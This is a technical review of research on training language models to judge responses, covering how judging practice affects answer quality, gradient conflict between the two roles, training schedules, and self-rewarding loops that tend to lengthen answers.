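Judging practice improved the model's answers by 2.7 points on average, nearly as much as training on answers did. Wang, Li and colleagues give a 5.7% gain as their main result, but this is a relative increase and includes the two tests of judging, on which a trained judge ought to do well. They also measured it against a starting model that was not told to reason first. That instruction alone raised the video average from 46.3 to 49.3, so almost half of the apparent gain on video came from the prompt.

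The format reward accounts for only 0.3 of the 2.7 points. The rest seems to come from learning which response is better, since the two copies differ only in whether they were rewarded for it. SFT on the same kind of comparisons, with GPT's written reasons as targets, lowered the average over the 22 tests to 52.8. Wang, Yue and Chen found the opposite when they trained base models on GPT-4o's critiques. The drop is a further sign that imitating critiques can harm a model that has already had extensive training.

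The gains were smaller in other models. On the same 22 tests, two versions of MiMo-VL, a stronger reasoning model, improved by 0.9 and 1.1 points. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision improved by 1.2 points on 20 tests. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers improved along with its judging for about 200 steps, peaked around step 350 and then began to get worse. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest overfitting as one possible cause. A developer who watched only the model's judging scores could miss this decline.

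These experiments provide little evidence about honesty. The closest is the result on HallusionBench, which tests whether a model is misled about what an image shows. The judge-trained model scored 71.3, up from 67.2. This shows improved accuracy, but not whether the model admits uncertainty more readily or resists a user who insists on a wrong description.

### A failure in programming

Training on judging did not improve answers in a similar experiment on code. In *Critique-Coder*, Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to decide whether programs solved the given problems. The programs came from a model that was worse at these problems than Qwen3-4B, so Qwen3-4B could learn little by copying them. After training on judging alone, it averaged 44.5% on five coding benchmarks, compared with 44.8% before training and 45.7% for a copy trained to solve problems.

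The average fell only slightly, but the score on the hard version of BigCodeBench fell further, from 20.9% to 17.6%. The LiveCodeBench score rose from 54.2% to 56.6%, but Ruan and colleagues had used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. They suspect that too much training on judging biases a model towards evaluating solutions when it should be writing them, and they got their best results when judging made up only a fifth of the training.

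Ruan and colleagues' labels could also be part of the problem. They counted a program as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests, because slow tests sometimes made good programs fail. The model therefore earned rewards for approving some programs with real bugs. Hard programming problems often require handling rare cases, and a model that learns to overlook them when judging programs may become more careless when writing them. The researchers did not test this, but a stricter threshold would be a simple way to do so.

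### Why judging practice might help

The usual explanation is that a model that gets better at finding errors in finished solutions also gets better at finding them in its own working. The corrupted-solution test supports this, with the reservations above. However, this explanation requires the model to learn where a solution goes wrong, and the reward depends only on whether it is wrong.

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) suggests that a model can practise verdicts for a long time without learning much about locating errors, at least on hard mathematics problems. Wu and Raghunathan had a verifier comment on another model's attempts at such problems, which that model then revised over as many as 20 rounds. Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts made its feedback just marginally more useful. When they also trained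 it to imitate the comments it made when it could see a reference solution, the share of problems solved rose to as much as double the share with an untrained verifier. The model solving the problems did not change, so the study does not test whether learning to evaluate changes how a model responds.

Judging may instead help because it gives the model practice at solving problems. To judge Response B in the coat problem, a model can work out the price, get £36 and reject £35 because the two do not match. GRPO then makes the whole output more likely, including the correct calculation. This would explain why the models trained to judge mathematics performed so similarly to those trained to solve it. It would also make the label "judging" misleading, because the useful part of the training would be the ordinary problem-solving that comes before the yes-or-no verdict.

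Practice at solving mathematics problems is probably not the whole explanation. If it were, training to judge should have had much the same effects as training to solve problems in the Qwen3 experiment, but only the copy trained to judge improved outside mathematics. VeriThinker's training also made models that do not reason at length slightly more accurate, even though its one-sentence verdicts left no room to work out a solution. Researchers could test the explanation more directly by counting how often a model's judgments contain a fresh solution, and by checking whether its answers still improve when it must judge without writing one.

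Better output formatting could also explain some of the gains, since a program that marks answers may give no credit to one it cannot find. In the Qwen3 experiment, the judging and solving prompts both asked for the final result in a box, so judging also gave the model practice with the answer format, but this matters little for a model that already scored 97.4% on MATH500. In the vision experiment, the format-only copy shows that format contributed a little. The small Qwen2.5 models had no such control, and their gains over the untrained model were only two or three points where we can measure them.

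Reinforcement learning might also improve these models regardless of what it rewards. Even random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math models, and most of the models in these experiments belong to the wider Qwen family. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, after several kinds of reinforcement learning, vision-language models attend more to the image while reasoning. It also warns that accuracy alone cannot distinguish better vision from better reasoning. Wang, Li and colleagues attribute their model's better perception to practice in judging, but other training on images might have had the same effect.

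The format-only copy is some evidence against this explanation, since it hardly improved after reinforcement learning on the same data. A stronger control would keep the training the same, including the reward for verdicts, but shuffle the correct and incorrect labels, as Chen, Ma and colleagues did for VeriThinker. That would show whether the gains in accuracy depend on learning to judge correctly.

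## Training both roles together

A developer who wants one model to both answer and judge will usually train it on both tasks. Every update for one task then changes weights that the other task uses, so the answers may get better or worse depending on how compatible the tasks are and how the developer combines them.

### Interference in a single training step

Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model performs a task. Let L_a be the answering loss and L_j the judging loss. Their gradients, g_a and g_j, point in the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A training step on judging therefore moves the weights θ a short way against g_j, to θ − η g_j, where η is the step size. If the step is small, the answering loss changes by

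L_a(θ − η g_j) − L_a(θ) ≈ −η g_a · g_j = −η ‖g_a‖ ‖g_j‖ cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two gradients. If the cosine is positive, the judging step also lowers the answering loss. If it is zero, the step has almost no effect on that loss. If it is negative, the answering loss rises, and the two tasks are in *gradient conflict*.

Suppose the answering gradient has length 2, the judging gradient has length 1.5, the cosine between them is −0.1 and the step size is 0.01. The dot product is 2 × 1.5 × (−0.1) = −0.3, so a step on judging raises the answering loss by 0.003. By the same formula, a step on answering lowers that loss by 0.01 × 2² = 0.04, so the judging step undoes about 7.5% of that improvement. If the developer instead combines the tasks in a single step and multiplies the judging loss by a weight λ, the answering loss changes by −0.01 × (4 − 0.3λ). This mild conflict slows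 the model's progress at answering, but the answering loss still falls unless λ exceeds about 13.

The formula describes one small step, and the gradients change over the thousands of steps in a training run. Common optimizers also rescale gradients before applying them. Even if the cosine is zero, the answers can change, because the loss covers only what the training rewards. If the reward depends on the final answer alone, solutions can become longer, blunter or more hesitant without any change in the loss.

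### How well conflict predicts harm

Strong gradient conflict seems to be rare in large language models, at least during pretraining. Li, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *PiKE*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on text in six languages and a 750-million-parameter model on English text from six domains. The cosine between the gradients for different languages rarely fell below −0.1, the value in the example above, and the cosines between the English domains stayed mostly positive. An algorithm that removes the conflicting part of each gradient did about as well as mixing the data, since it had little to remove.

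Conflict may also be a poor predictor of the final result. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, trained small models to draw five-by-five grids of coloured squares from descriptions and to answer questions about such grids, with every weight shared between the two tasks. Across 63 training runs with different algorithms, data proportions and random seeds, conflict early in training was at best weakly related to the final score. Models trained with one algorithm could not draw at all, yet their conflict measurements looked normal.

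In a separate test, they removed a growing share of the conflict at every training step. Removing all of it changed the average score on the two tasks by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than the variation between random seeds. However, there was hardly any conflict to remove, since its average magnitude began at 0.005 on a scale where 1 would mean exactly opposed gradients. The experiment therefore cannot rule out harm from strong conflict. Its models were also small, with fewer than seven million parameters.

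Neither study trained a model to judge responses, so the cosine between judging and answering could differ quite a bit from those they measured. A developer would learn more by tracking the model's answers directly. In the grid experiment, the final training loss predicted the score far better than any measure of conflict.

### Mixing, alternating or judging first

Chen, Wang and colleagues, whose judge-trained models solved about as many problems as their solver-trained ones, also tested three ways of combining judging and solving. One copy of each model practised both tasks in every step. Another judged solutions for 400 steps, then solved problems for 600. A third alternated, solving problems for several steps and then judging the solutions it had just written. Each copy trained for 1,000 steps in total, as did the solving-only control. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on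 the same six mathematics tests.

| Model size | Solving only | Mixed | Judging first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2 | 21.1 | 21.6 | 22.7 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 28.5 | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 37.2 | 38.7 | 40.3 |

Alternating scored highest at every model size, beating the next-best method by 0.3 to 1.4 points. At seven billion parameters, the judging-first copy scored slightly lower than the control and the mixed copy scored 1.7 points lower, although Chen and colleagues say that their combined schedules consistently beat solving practice alone. Much of the mixed copy's shortfall came from the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where it scored 9.8% and the control scored 18.1%. Without AIME 2025, the mixed copy trails the control by 0.4 points and the judging-first copy leads it by 0.9. Differences this small could come from chance variation between training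 runs.

The gradient formula does not explain why alternating between the tasks would work better than mixing them. Two small steps, one on each task, move the weights by almost the same amount as one step on both, because the difference depends on the square of the step size. The explanation probably lies in practical details of training. Chen and colleagues say that answering dominates mixed training. One untested possibility is that judging examples produce smaller gradients, so answering examples outweigh them in a mixed step, whereas a separate phase could let the optimizer rescale them.

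Alternating is not always better than mixing. Li, Deng and colleagues pretrained 750-million-parameter models and got higher accuracy when each batch contained every kind of text than when they cycled through the kinds one batch at a time.

Duo and colleagues found a much larger benefit from judging first. They trained their Qwen3 model to judge for 145 steps and then to solve mathematics problems for 105, while the control practised solving for all 250. Another copy began with an equal mixture of judging and solving examples, then moved on to solving. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, then average length in thousands of tokens.

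| Test | Starting model | Solving only | Judging, then solving | Mixture, then solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (5 tests) | 74.0 / 22.6 | 76.1 / 23.4 | 79.8 / 14.8 | 79.7 / 16.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 63.0 / 12.0 | 61.2 / 12.1 | 66.4 / 11.2 | 63.7 / 16.1 |
| IFEval | 80.6 / 3.2 | 79.9 / 4.1 | 86.4 / 4.6 | 80.4 / 7.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | 57.4 / 20.6 | 58.2 / 22.8 | 63.9 / 18.7 | 56.4 / 26.7 |
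| MMLU-Redux | 86.8 / 2.1 | 85.4 / 2.1 | 87.0 / 1.5 | 87.1 / 3.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 84.6 / 7.7 | 83.6 / 7.9 | 86.8 / 9.6 | 87.4 / 7.9 |

The judging-first copy beat the control by 3.7 points in mathematics and scored higher on all five other tests. Most of the improvement in mathematics seems to have come from the solving stage, since the model had reached only 75.9% after judging alone. Outside mathematics, almost all of the improvement seems to have come from judging, since the average was 77.8% after judging and 78.1% after solving.

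The mathematical solutions also became much shorter, though by slightly less than the 42% Duo and colleagues report. That figure averages the percentage cuts on the five tests, so a 71% cut in the short MATH500 solutions counts as much as smaller cuts in much longer ones. The mean length fell by about 37%, from 23.4 to 14.8 thousand tokens, and by about 35% compared with the starting model, so the choice of baseline makes little difference here. The training included no penalty for length. On IFEval and ZebraLogic, however, the judging-first copy wrote more than the control did.

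Duo and colleagues attribute the shorter solutions to less backtracking. At each step of the solving stage, they sampled 1,000 outputs and counted occurrences of 14 words that can signal a change of direction, such as "but", "however", "actually" and "wait". Both the number and the frequency of these words fell substantially. The fall in frequency is the better evidence, because a shorter text contains fewer of almost any common word. In a sample problem about polar coordinates, the solving-only copy finds the right answer and then keeps rechecking it, while the judging-first copy writes a few short sentences and stops.

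This is weak evidence that practice at judging reduced the backtracking. Duo and colleagues describe the counts only for the judging-first copy, so the trend can't be compared with the one under ordinary solving practice. The words they count also include "while" and "still", which often don't signal a change of mind. A stronger test would count actual returns to earlier steps in both copies' solutions to the same problems.

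The mixture copy matched the judging-first copy in mathematics, but scored 6.0 points lower on IFEval and 7.5 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Duo and colleagues attribute this to interference between the two objectives. Compared with the control, which had ordinary solving practice, the mixture copy scored 3.6 points higher in mathematics and did better on four of the five other tests, but scored 1.8 points lower in programming. Its main disadvantage was that its answers outside mathematics were longer, averaging 12.4 thousand tokens against the control's 9.8 thousand.

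Mixing therefore seems to have lost some of the benefit of judging first, rather than doing much harm. If the mixed stage had as many steps as the judging stage it replaced, it would have contained only about half as many judging examples. That could explain the lower scores without any interference. Giving the judging-first copy half as much judging practice would help test this explanation.

It is hard to say why judging first helped the Qwen3 model so much more than the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The Qwen3 model was larger and already reasoned at length, so it had more unnecessary checking to cut. Duo and colleagues did not try alternating, so we cannot tell whether it would have worked even better.

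### Adding judging data to answer training

Several developers have built joint training into complete systems and report better answers, but few compare their systems with a good generation-only control.

One of the better comparisons comes from Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Putting the Value Back in RL*. As a model writes solutions during reinforcement learning, their method turns each solution into a judging example whose target is the single word "Yes" or "No". The training maximizes

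J = J_RL + λ J_verify,

where J_RL rewards correct solutions, J_verify is the SFT objective for the verdicts, and λ sets the weight on judging. The verdicts contain no teacher's reasoning and never serve as rewards, so any effect on the answers should be direct spillover. The control copies used reinforcement learning alone and trained for the same amount of time.

The effect depended on the reinforcement learning algorithm. With leave-one-out PPO, joint training made the model's first answers more accurate at both 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. This algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for the other solutions to the same problem but, unlike GRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation. The paper's main claim is a gain of over 20% in mathematics when the model writes many solutions and uses its own verdicts to choose among them. This gain therefore partly reflects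 better judging.

When Sareen and colleagues increased λ with GRPO, judging accuracy rose from about 50%, no better than guessing, to about 80%, but solving accuracy fell from about 54% to 35%. With leave-one-out PPO, judging improved by a similar amount, while solving accuracy peaked at around λ = 1 and then declined slightly. The reason for the difference is unclear. The 19-point loss with GRPO shows that judging practice can badly interfere with answering, even if gradient conflict is rare in pretraining.

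In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) used SFT alone to train Gemma models, Google's small open models, on both correct solutions and written checks of other solutions. The resulting models had a higher Pass@N, the share of problems for which at least one of N attempts is correct, than copies trained only on the correct solutions. Pass@N can also rise when a model's attempts become more varied, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its typical answer is better.

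The gain was larger on two word-manipulation tasks than on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A program wrote accurate checks for the word tasks, but a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the math checks and sometimes made mistakes. In both cases, the checks could have taught the model to do the task as well as to judge answers. The paper's best-known result, a rise from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, is not evidence about how the model's own answers changed, because there the trained model only chose among solutions that Gemini had written.

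Adding judging practice seems to help vision-language models modestly. In *SPARK*, Liu, Zang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to solve mathematics problems with images and reused its solutions as judging examples. Its average score on seven tests rose from 49.1% to 58.8%, but a copy trained only to solve problems reached 55.2%. A simpler combination of solving and judging reached 56.5%, 1.3 points above that copy. The full method added another 2.3 points, but it also taught the model to correct its wrong answers, so the improvement cannot all be attributed to judging.

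*V1* reports that training a model both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs improved single-answer accuracy over ordinary reinforcement learning, by 8.7% in the best case. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues similarly found that devoting a small share of training to judging helped a programming model, although training on judging alone did not.

### When the model also rewards itself

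For the URPO system, Lu and colleagues trained a single model to solve mathematics and programming problems with known answers, rank responses whose correct order was known, and answer open-ended requests, for which its own scores served as rewards. The results are harder to interpret because learning to rank could have changed the model's answers to open-ended requests either directly or by changing the scores used as rewards.

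For the ranking task, the reward was Kendall's τ, which measures how well two orderings agree. For N responses,

τ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ sign[(s_i − s_j)(g_i − g_j)],

where s_i is the model's score for response i, g_i gives that response's place in the known order (higher for better responses), and the sum runs over every pair. A perfect ranking earns 1 and a completely reversed one earns −1. If a model ranks three responses and gets two of the three pairs the right way round, it earns (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. The first 100 training steps left out the open-ended requests, so that the model could improve as a judge before its scores became rewards.

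The controls were trained on the same kinds of mathematics, programming and open-ended tasks, but their rewards for open-ended answers came from a separate, frozen judge trained on the ranking data. The table compares URPO with the control that used the better of two such judges. For AlpacaEval, GPT-4o graded the quality of answers to open-ended requests. The mathematics column shows the average score on six tests.

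| Starting model | AlpacaEval, separate judge | AlpacaEval, URPO | Mathematics, separate judge | Mathematics, URPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 42.2 | 44.8 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 39.4 | 42.4 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B base | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with extra mathematics training | 36.2 | 41.5 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

URPO improved scores for open-ended answers by 2.5 to 5.3 points in all four cases. In mathematics, its advantage was 3.0 points for one starting model and at most 1.0 for the others. The mathematics scores are the better test of direct spillover because a program checked those answers, so the model's own verdicts did not affect their rewards. Sharing weights with a judge seems not to have harmed problem-solving and may have helped a little.

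Lu and colleagues also varied the proportions of the three kinds of data. Tripling the share of judging data barely changed the mathematics average, from 35.7% to 35.8%, and lowered the AlpacaEval score from 44.8 to 42.1. When they removed the open-ended requests, which also removed every reward based on the model's own scores, the mathematics average fell only to 35.0%, but the AlpacaEval score fell to 31.4.

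Lu and colleagues trained a version without judging data, which scored 62.4% at judging, against about 85% for the versions with judging data. They don't report how well it answered. That would have been the most useful comparison for our question, showing whether practice at judging improves a model that rewards itself.

### Learning from feedback without learning to judge

Some joint methods have the model judge its own solution and then try again. In *PAG* (2025), for example, one model alternates between solving a problem and checking its solution, and reinforcement learning trains both roles across several turns. If a model trained this way also gives better first answers, the improvement may come from practice at judging, but it may also come from practice at using feedback to improve its work.

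Wu and Raghunathan found that a model can improve by practicing with feedback, without being trained to give that feedback itself. They trained a model to solve problems over several rounds, with comments from a separate, frozen verifier. The reward depended only on whether the final solution was correct. First-attempt accuracy, measured without any verifier, rose by about 30% in relative terms, even though ordinary reinforcement learning had already stopped improving the model.

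The model that wrote the solutions was not trained as a judge, so evaluator training cannot explain this improvement. In a single model trained in both roles, the same benefit could be mistaken for an effect of learning to judge. A fair test of methods such as PAG would therefore include a control model that revises its solutions using comments from a separate verifier.

### Ways to limit interference

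The simplest precaution is to train the model to judge before training it to answer, which gives it a chance to recover from any damage to its answers. However, this leaves less of a fixed training budget for answering, and the model may become a worse judge during the second stage, as one of Chen, Wang and colleagues' models did when it practised only solving. Worse judging matters mainly if the model must also evaluate responses after training.

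Alternating keeps both skills in practice and gives the judge examples of the model's current mistakes. Judging those examples takes extra computation, and the developer must decide how long each phase lasts. Chen and colleagues describe their schedule as hand-designed and have no general rule for setting it.

A lower weight on judging is easy to try, but the right value may not carry over from one algorithm to another. The GRPO results show why a developer should measure answering accuracy, not just the judging score, at several weights. Sareen and colleagues raised λ gradually, reaching its full value three-quarters of the way through training.

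Algorithms that remove gradient conflict offer another kind of control, but they need memory to store a separate gradient for each task, which Li, Deng and colleagues consider impractical for very large models. The algorithms would also be of little use if the gradients rarely conflict.

A developer can give each role its own adapter, a small set of added weights, and freeze the rest of the model. Training the judging adapter then has no effect on the answers, because the model does not use that adapter when it answers. The developer must store two adapters and switch between them, and a small adapter may limit how much the model can learn. The answers also miss out on any improvement that judging practice would have brought.

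Adding a separate output layer for verdicts does not give the same protection, because training the model to judge still updates the layers underneath. Sareen and colleagues tested this design and found that the models were worse at both solving and judging than models that wrote verdicts as ordinary text.

Using two separate models removes direct spillover completely, but it doesn't block the reward route. It also requires training, storing and running a second network. A separate evaluator isn't necessarily more accurate. When Sareen and colleagues trained a separate verifier on solutions saved from the same run, it was about as accurate as the shared model.

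## Loops in which a model rewards its own answers

In a *self-rewarding loop*, a model answers prompts, scores its own answers, trains on the scores and repeats. The loop needs no answer key, so developers can use it for essays, advice and other requests that a program cannot mark. It depends on the reward route, in which the model learns to write the kinds of answers it favours as a judge.

### One round of the loop

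Yuan and colleagues built the best-known version of this loop in 2024 from Llama 2 70B, a base model that is long out of date. Their experiment is still useful because they trained the model to evaluate responses and had it reward its own answers in separate stages, so we can examine the effect of each.

Yuan and colleagues first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model to answer prompts and to judge answers. They trained it to answer on 3,200 prompts with highly rated human answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. They trained it to judge on 1,630 evaluation examples, made from prompts in the same collection that had several responses ranked by people. A copy of the model trained only on the 3,200 answers wrote a short justification and a score out of five for each response, so none of the justifications came from a stronger model. Yuan and colleagues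 kept the evaluations whose scores ranked the responses in the same order as people had.

The resulting model, M1, then wrote four answers to each of a new set of prompts and scored each of its answers three times. A separate, fixed model supplied the prompts, in the style of the originals. Yuan and colleagues averaged the three scores and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, dropping the prompt if the two tied. For example, if the four averages were 4.0, 3.3, 4.7 and 3.7, the 4.7 answer would be the preferred response, the 3.3 answer would be the dispreferred one, and the other two would not be used.

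DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and scored its own answers, and DPO on 6,942 pairs produced M3. Yuan and colleagues used an outside model, Claude 2, to decide when to stop training, so the loop was not completely closed.

### What the evaluation examples did

Yuan and colleagues tested whether learning to judge had changed the model's answers by comparing M1 with the copy trained only on the 3,200 answers. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 256 prompts in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the two verdicts differed. M1 won 30.5% of the comparisons and the other model won 30.9%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the evaluation examples had no impact on instruction following.

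The sample is too small for such a firm conclusion. If one model wins a share p₁ of n comparisons and the other wins a share p₂, the standard error of the difference is

√( [p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²] / n ) = √( 0.614 / 256 ) ≈ 0.049.

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 10 percentage points. The true difference could therefore be anywhere from about 10 points in favour of the answers-only copy to about 9 points in favour of M1, which rules out a large effect but not a modest one.

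Mathematics scores did change on GSM8K, where the answers-only copy scored 50.7% and M1 scored 60.3%, a gap far too large to be chance on a test with over a thousand problems. The base model had scored 56.8%, so training on answers alone lowered the score, and adding evaluation examples more than made up for the loss. Practice at judging may explain this, but M1 also trained on about 50% more examples, and every evaluation gave it practice at writing out reasons before reaching a conclusion. A generation-only control with 1,630 extra answers would have helped to separate these explanations. The benefit did not appear on MT-Bench, where M1's mathematics score was almost unchanged and its reasoning score fell from 5.30 to 4.35, although each category has only ten questions.

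Another group later trained a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the same evaluation examples. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) reports that the model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 22.9% to 25.5%. However, the researchers themselves measured the starting score at 24.6%, which leaves a gain of less than one point. On Arena-Hard, the score rose from 20.6% to 24.2%. This experiment had no generation-only control either, so we can say at most that a small amount of evaluation data did not harm the answers and may have helped slightly.

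### What the self-reward did

After M1, the training pairs contained only answers and no judging examples, so the later changes must have come by the reward route. In the table, AlpacaEval is the share of comparisons the model won against GPT-4 Turbo, as graded by GPT-4, and length is the average number of characters in its AlpacaEval answers. Natural Questions tests factual knowledge, and the last column shows how often the model agreed with people about which of two responses was better.

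| Model | AlpacaEval (%) | Length | GSM8K (%) | Natural Questions (%) | Judging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | – | – | 50.7 | 34.4 | 65.1 |
| M1 | 9.9 | 1,092 | 60.3 | 35.5 | 78.7 |
| M2 | 15.4 | 1,552 | 59.3 | 33.1 | 80.4 |
| M3 | 20.4 | 2,552 | 57.7 | 31.9 | 81.7 |

Over two rounds of self-reward, the model's AlpacaEval win rate doubled and its answers became 2.3 times as long, while it got slightly worse at mathematics and factual questions. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have contributed to the higher win rates. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each one, and agreed with GPT-4 that the later models were better. Their agreement gives some support to GPT-4's judgments, but length can sway people too.

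The evaluation examples did matter to the loop, because they made the model's scores usable. When Yuan and colleagues ran the loop from the answers-only copy, the model often failed to follow the scoring format, and most of its valid scores were 4. That left only 541 pairs for the first round and 429 for the second. The model still improved, but much less. We can't tell how much of the shortfall came from worse scores and how much from fewer pairs.

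In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) reran the loop on a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They also reported AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, a statistical estimate of how often an answer would win if length gave it no advantage.

| Rounds of self-reward | Win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Length |
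|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1 | 23.5 | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.7 | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2 | 24.8 | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4 | 24.0 | 2,871 |

At least for this model, three rounds of self-reward mostly taught it to write longer responses. The ordinary win rate rose by 12 points, but the length-controlled rate ended about where it started. The first round may have brought a real improvement of about three points, which was lost over the next two. GSM8K accuracy hardly changed.

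### How a judge's taste becomes the model's style

A slight preference in the judge can become a strong habit in the answers. Suppose a model writes plain and padded versions of equally good answers equally often. When a pair contains one of each, the judge picks the padded version 60% of the time. Let d be the amount by which training raises the log-probability of the padded version relative to the plain one. The DPO loss is lowest when

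σ(βd) = 0.6, so d = (1/β) ln(0.6 / 0.4).

With β = 0.1, the value Yuan and colleagues used, d is about 4.05. This multiplies the odds of a padded answer by e^4.05, or about 58, so the model goes from padding half its answers to 98% of them. Real training stops well short of this point, but the next round starts from the new model and pushes in the same direction again.

A model that judges its own answers can learn to write longer ones even if it judges poorly. On a standard test of judging, Zhou and colleagues found that the self-trained judge built on the weaker Mistral-7B base model was right only about half the time, no better than guessing. Its answers still grew by 24% over three rounds. A steady preference for length adds up over thousands of pairs, while random errors about quality tend to cancel out.

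A developer can also put stylistic preferences into the judge's instructions. Under Yuan and colleagues' five-point scale, an answer earned its fourth point partly for addressing the question "directly and comprehensively" in the manner of an AI assistant. The fifth point required an answer without extraneous information, but answers still grew longer. None of the five criteria mentions factual accuracy. This could help explain why scores on factual questions fell while GPT-4 judged the answers to be better, although training on chat prompts often slightly reduces a model's accuracy on such tests anyway.

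The contrast between good and bad answers seems to drive much of the change. Yuan and colleagues also tried SFT on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, without including any low-scoring answers. The resulting model was no better than the answers-only copy, winning 29% of comparisons and losing 30%.

The existing mathematical theory of self-rewarding loops does not model the judge's preferences. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* that, under certain assumptions, the influence of a poor starting model shrinks exponentially over the rounds. The reward in their proof is the log-probability that the model gives its own response, log π_t(y | x), rather than a score that it writes as a judge. Maximizing this reward while staying close to the current model raises every probability to a power greater than one and rescales the results, so likely answers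 become more likely. This explains how a model could become more consistent, but not whether a model that prefers long answers will stop lengthening them.

### Training the judge inside the loop

Yuan and colleagues gave the model no further training in judging after M1. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* adds this training, again without outside labels. The model writes seven answers to each prompt and judges each answer 11 times. For the answer whose scores vary most, the model then acts as a *meta-judge*, comparing pairs of its own judgments and picking the better one. DPO trains the model on pairs of answers in all four rounds and on pairs of judgments in the first two.

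To keep the answers from growing longer, the researchers treated all scores near the top as equal and took the shortest answer in that group as the preferred one. From the group near the bottom, they took the longest as the dispreferred one. A parameter ρ sets the width of each group. If the scores run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, every answer scoring at least 4.2 belongs to the top group. Setting ρ to zero turns the length control off.

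With length control, average answer length grew only from 1,899 to 2,003 characters over the whole run, while the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. When the researchers turned the control off for only the fourth round, the average reached 2,212, a modest 7% increase over the third round. In a matching run without the meta-judge, a strict setting of the length-control parameter ρ lowered the ordinary win rate from 36.1% to 32.0% but raised the length-controlled rate from 34.7% to 35.8%. Choosing by the ordinary win rate alone would therefore have favored the wordier model.

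The judge also began giving higher scores to the same answers. Its average score for a fixed set of answers from the original Llama model rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds. DPO uses only the order of the answers, so raising every score equally would do no harm. But once most scores are close to five, they can barely separate good answers from better ones.

Much of this generosity seems to come from the meta-judge, which is the same model grading its own judgments, with nothing outside the loop to correct its mistakes. After one round of training, it preferred the judgment that gave the higher score 98% of the time, up from 63%. It also picked whichever judgment came first in 68% of comparisons, up from 44%. The researchers blame this bias for holding back further improvement in the third round.

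Training the judge still appears to have improved the answers. Ordinary self-reward with the same length control reached a length-controlled win rate of 35.5%, about four points lower than with a trained judge. On Arena-Hard the gap was only 1.8 points, within the margin of error.

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Its model, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers and compares every pair several times. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. A judgment earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking from all the comparisons, and −1 if it disagrees. This trains the judge to be consistent but not necessarily right, since a judge that always preferred flowery prose would earn +1 for every judgment.

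Their length control counts a comparison only if the two answers differ in length by less than about 20%, and it gives more credit to a shorter winner. Summaries stayed near 600 tokens with this control but passed 1,000 within a few training steps without it. Even with the control, by the end of training the model's summaries were 12% longer than the starting model's and its stories were 21% longer, although its AlpacaEval answers were 3% shorter.

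Ou and colleagues also switched off each reward in turn, which gives a rare test of direct spillover on open-ended requests.

| Rewards used in training | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 52.4 | 55.1 |
| For judgments only | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| For answers only | 54.5 | 65.5 |
| For both | 59.9 | 69.9 |

When the model was trained only to judge, its answers stayed about as good as before. When its verdicts also served as rewards for its answers, the same judging practice added more than five points. The most likely explanation is that the practice improved the rewards rather than improving the answers directly. Reinforcement learning on externally checked verdicts seemed to improve answers in mathematics, but that doesn't conflict with these results, because the judging practice here lasted only a few dozen steps and rewarded agreement rather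 than correctness.

### Fixed and moving judges

In most of these loops, the judge changes as the model trains. A developer could instead use a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge. Its standards would stay the same but could become outdated.

*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) compared training Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a frozen judge and with a judge that changed at every step. The judge writes a description of what an answer lacks. A program then converts the answer and the description into vectors and uses their similarity as the score. In comparisons with the starting model on 1,000 prompts, the copy trained with the frozen judge won 52.0% and the copy trained with the changing judge won 51.3%.

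Stranges and Yang suggest that a frozen judge gives more stable feedback. That is plausible, but the difference of 0.7 points has a 95% margin of error of about four points, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of judge works better. Even a judge that gave random ratings produced a model that won 49.9% of the time, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The loop barely changed the answers, so it is a poor test of the effects of a drifting judge.

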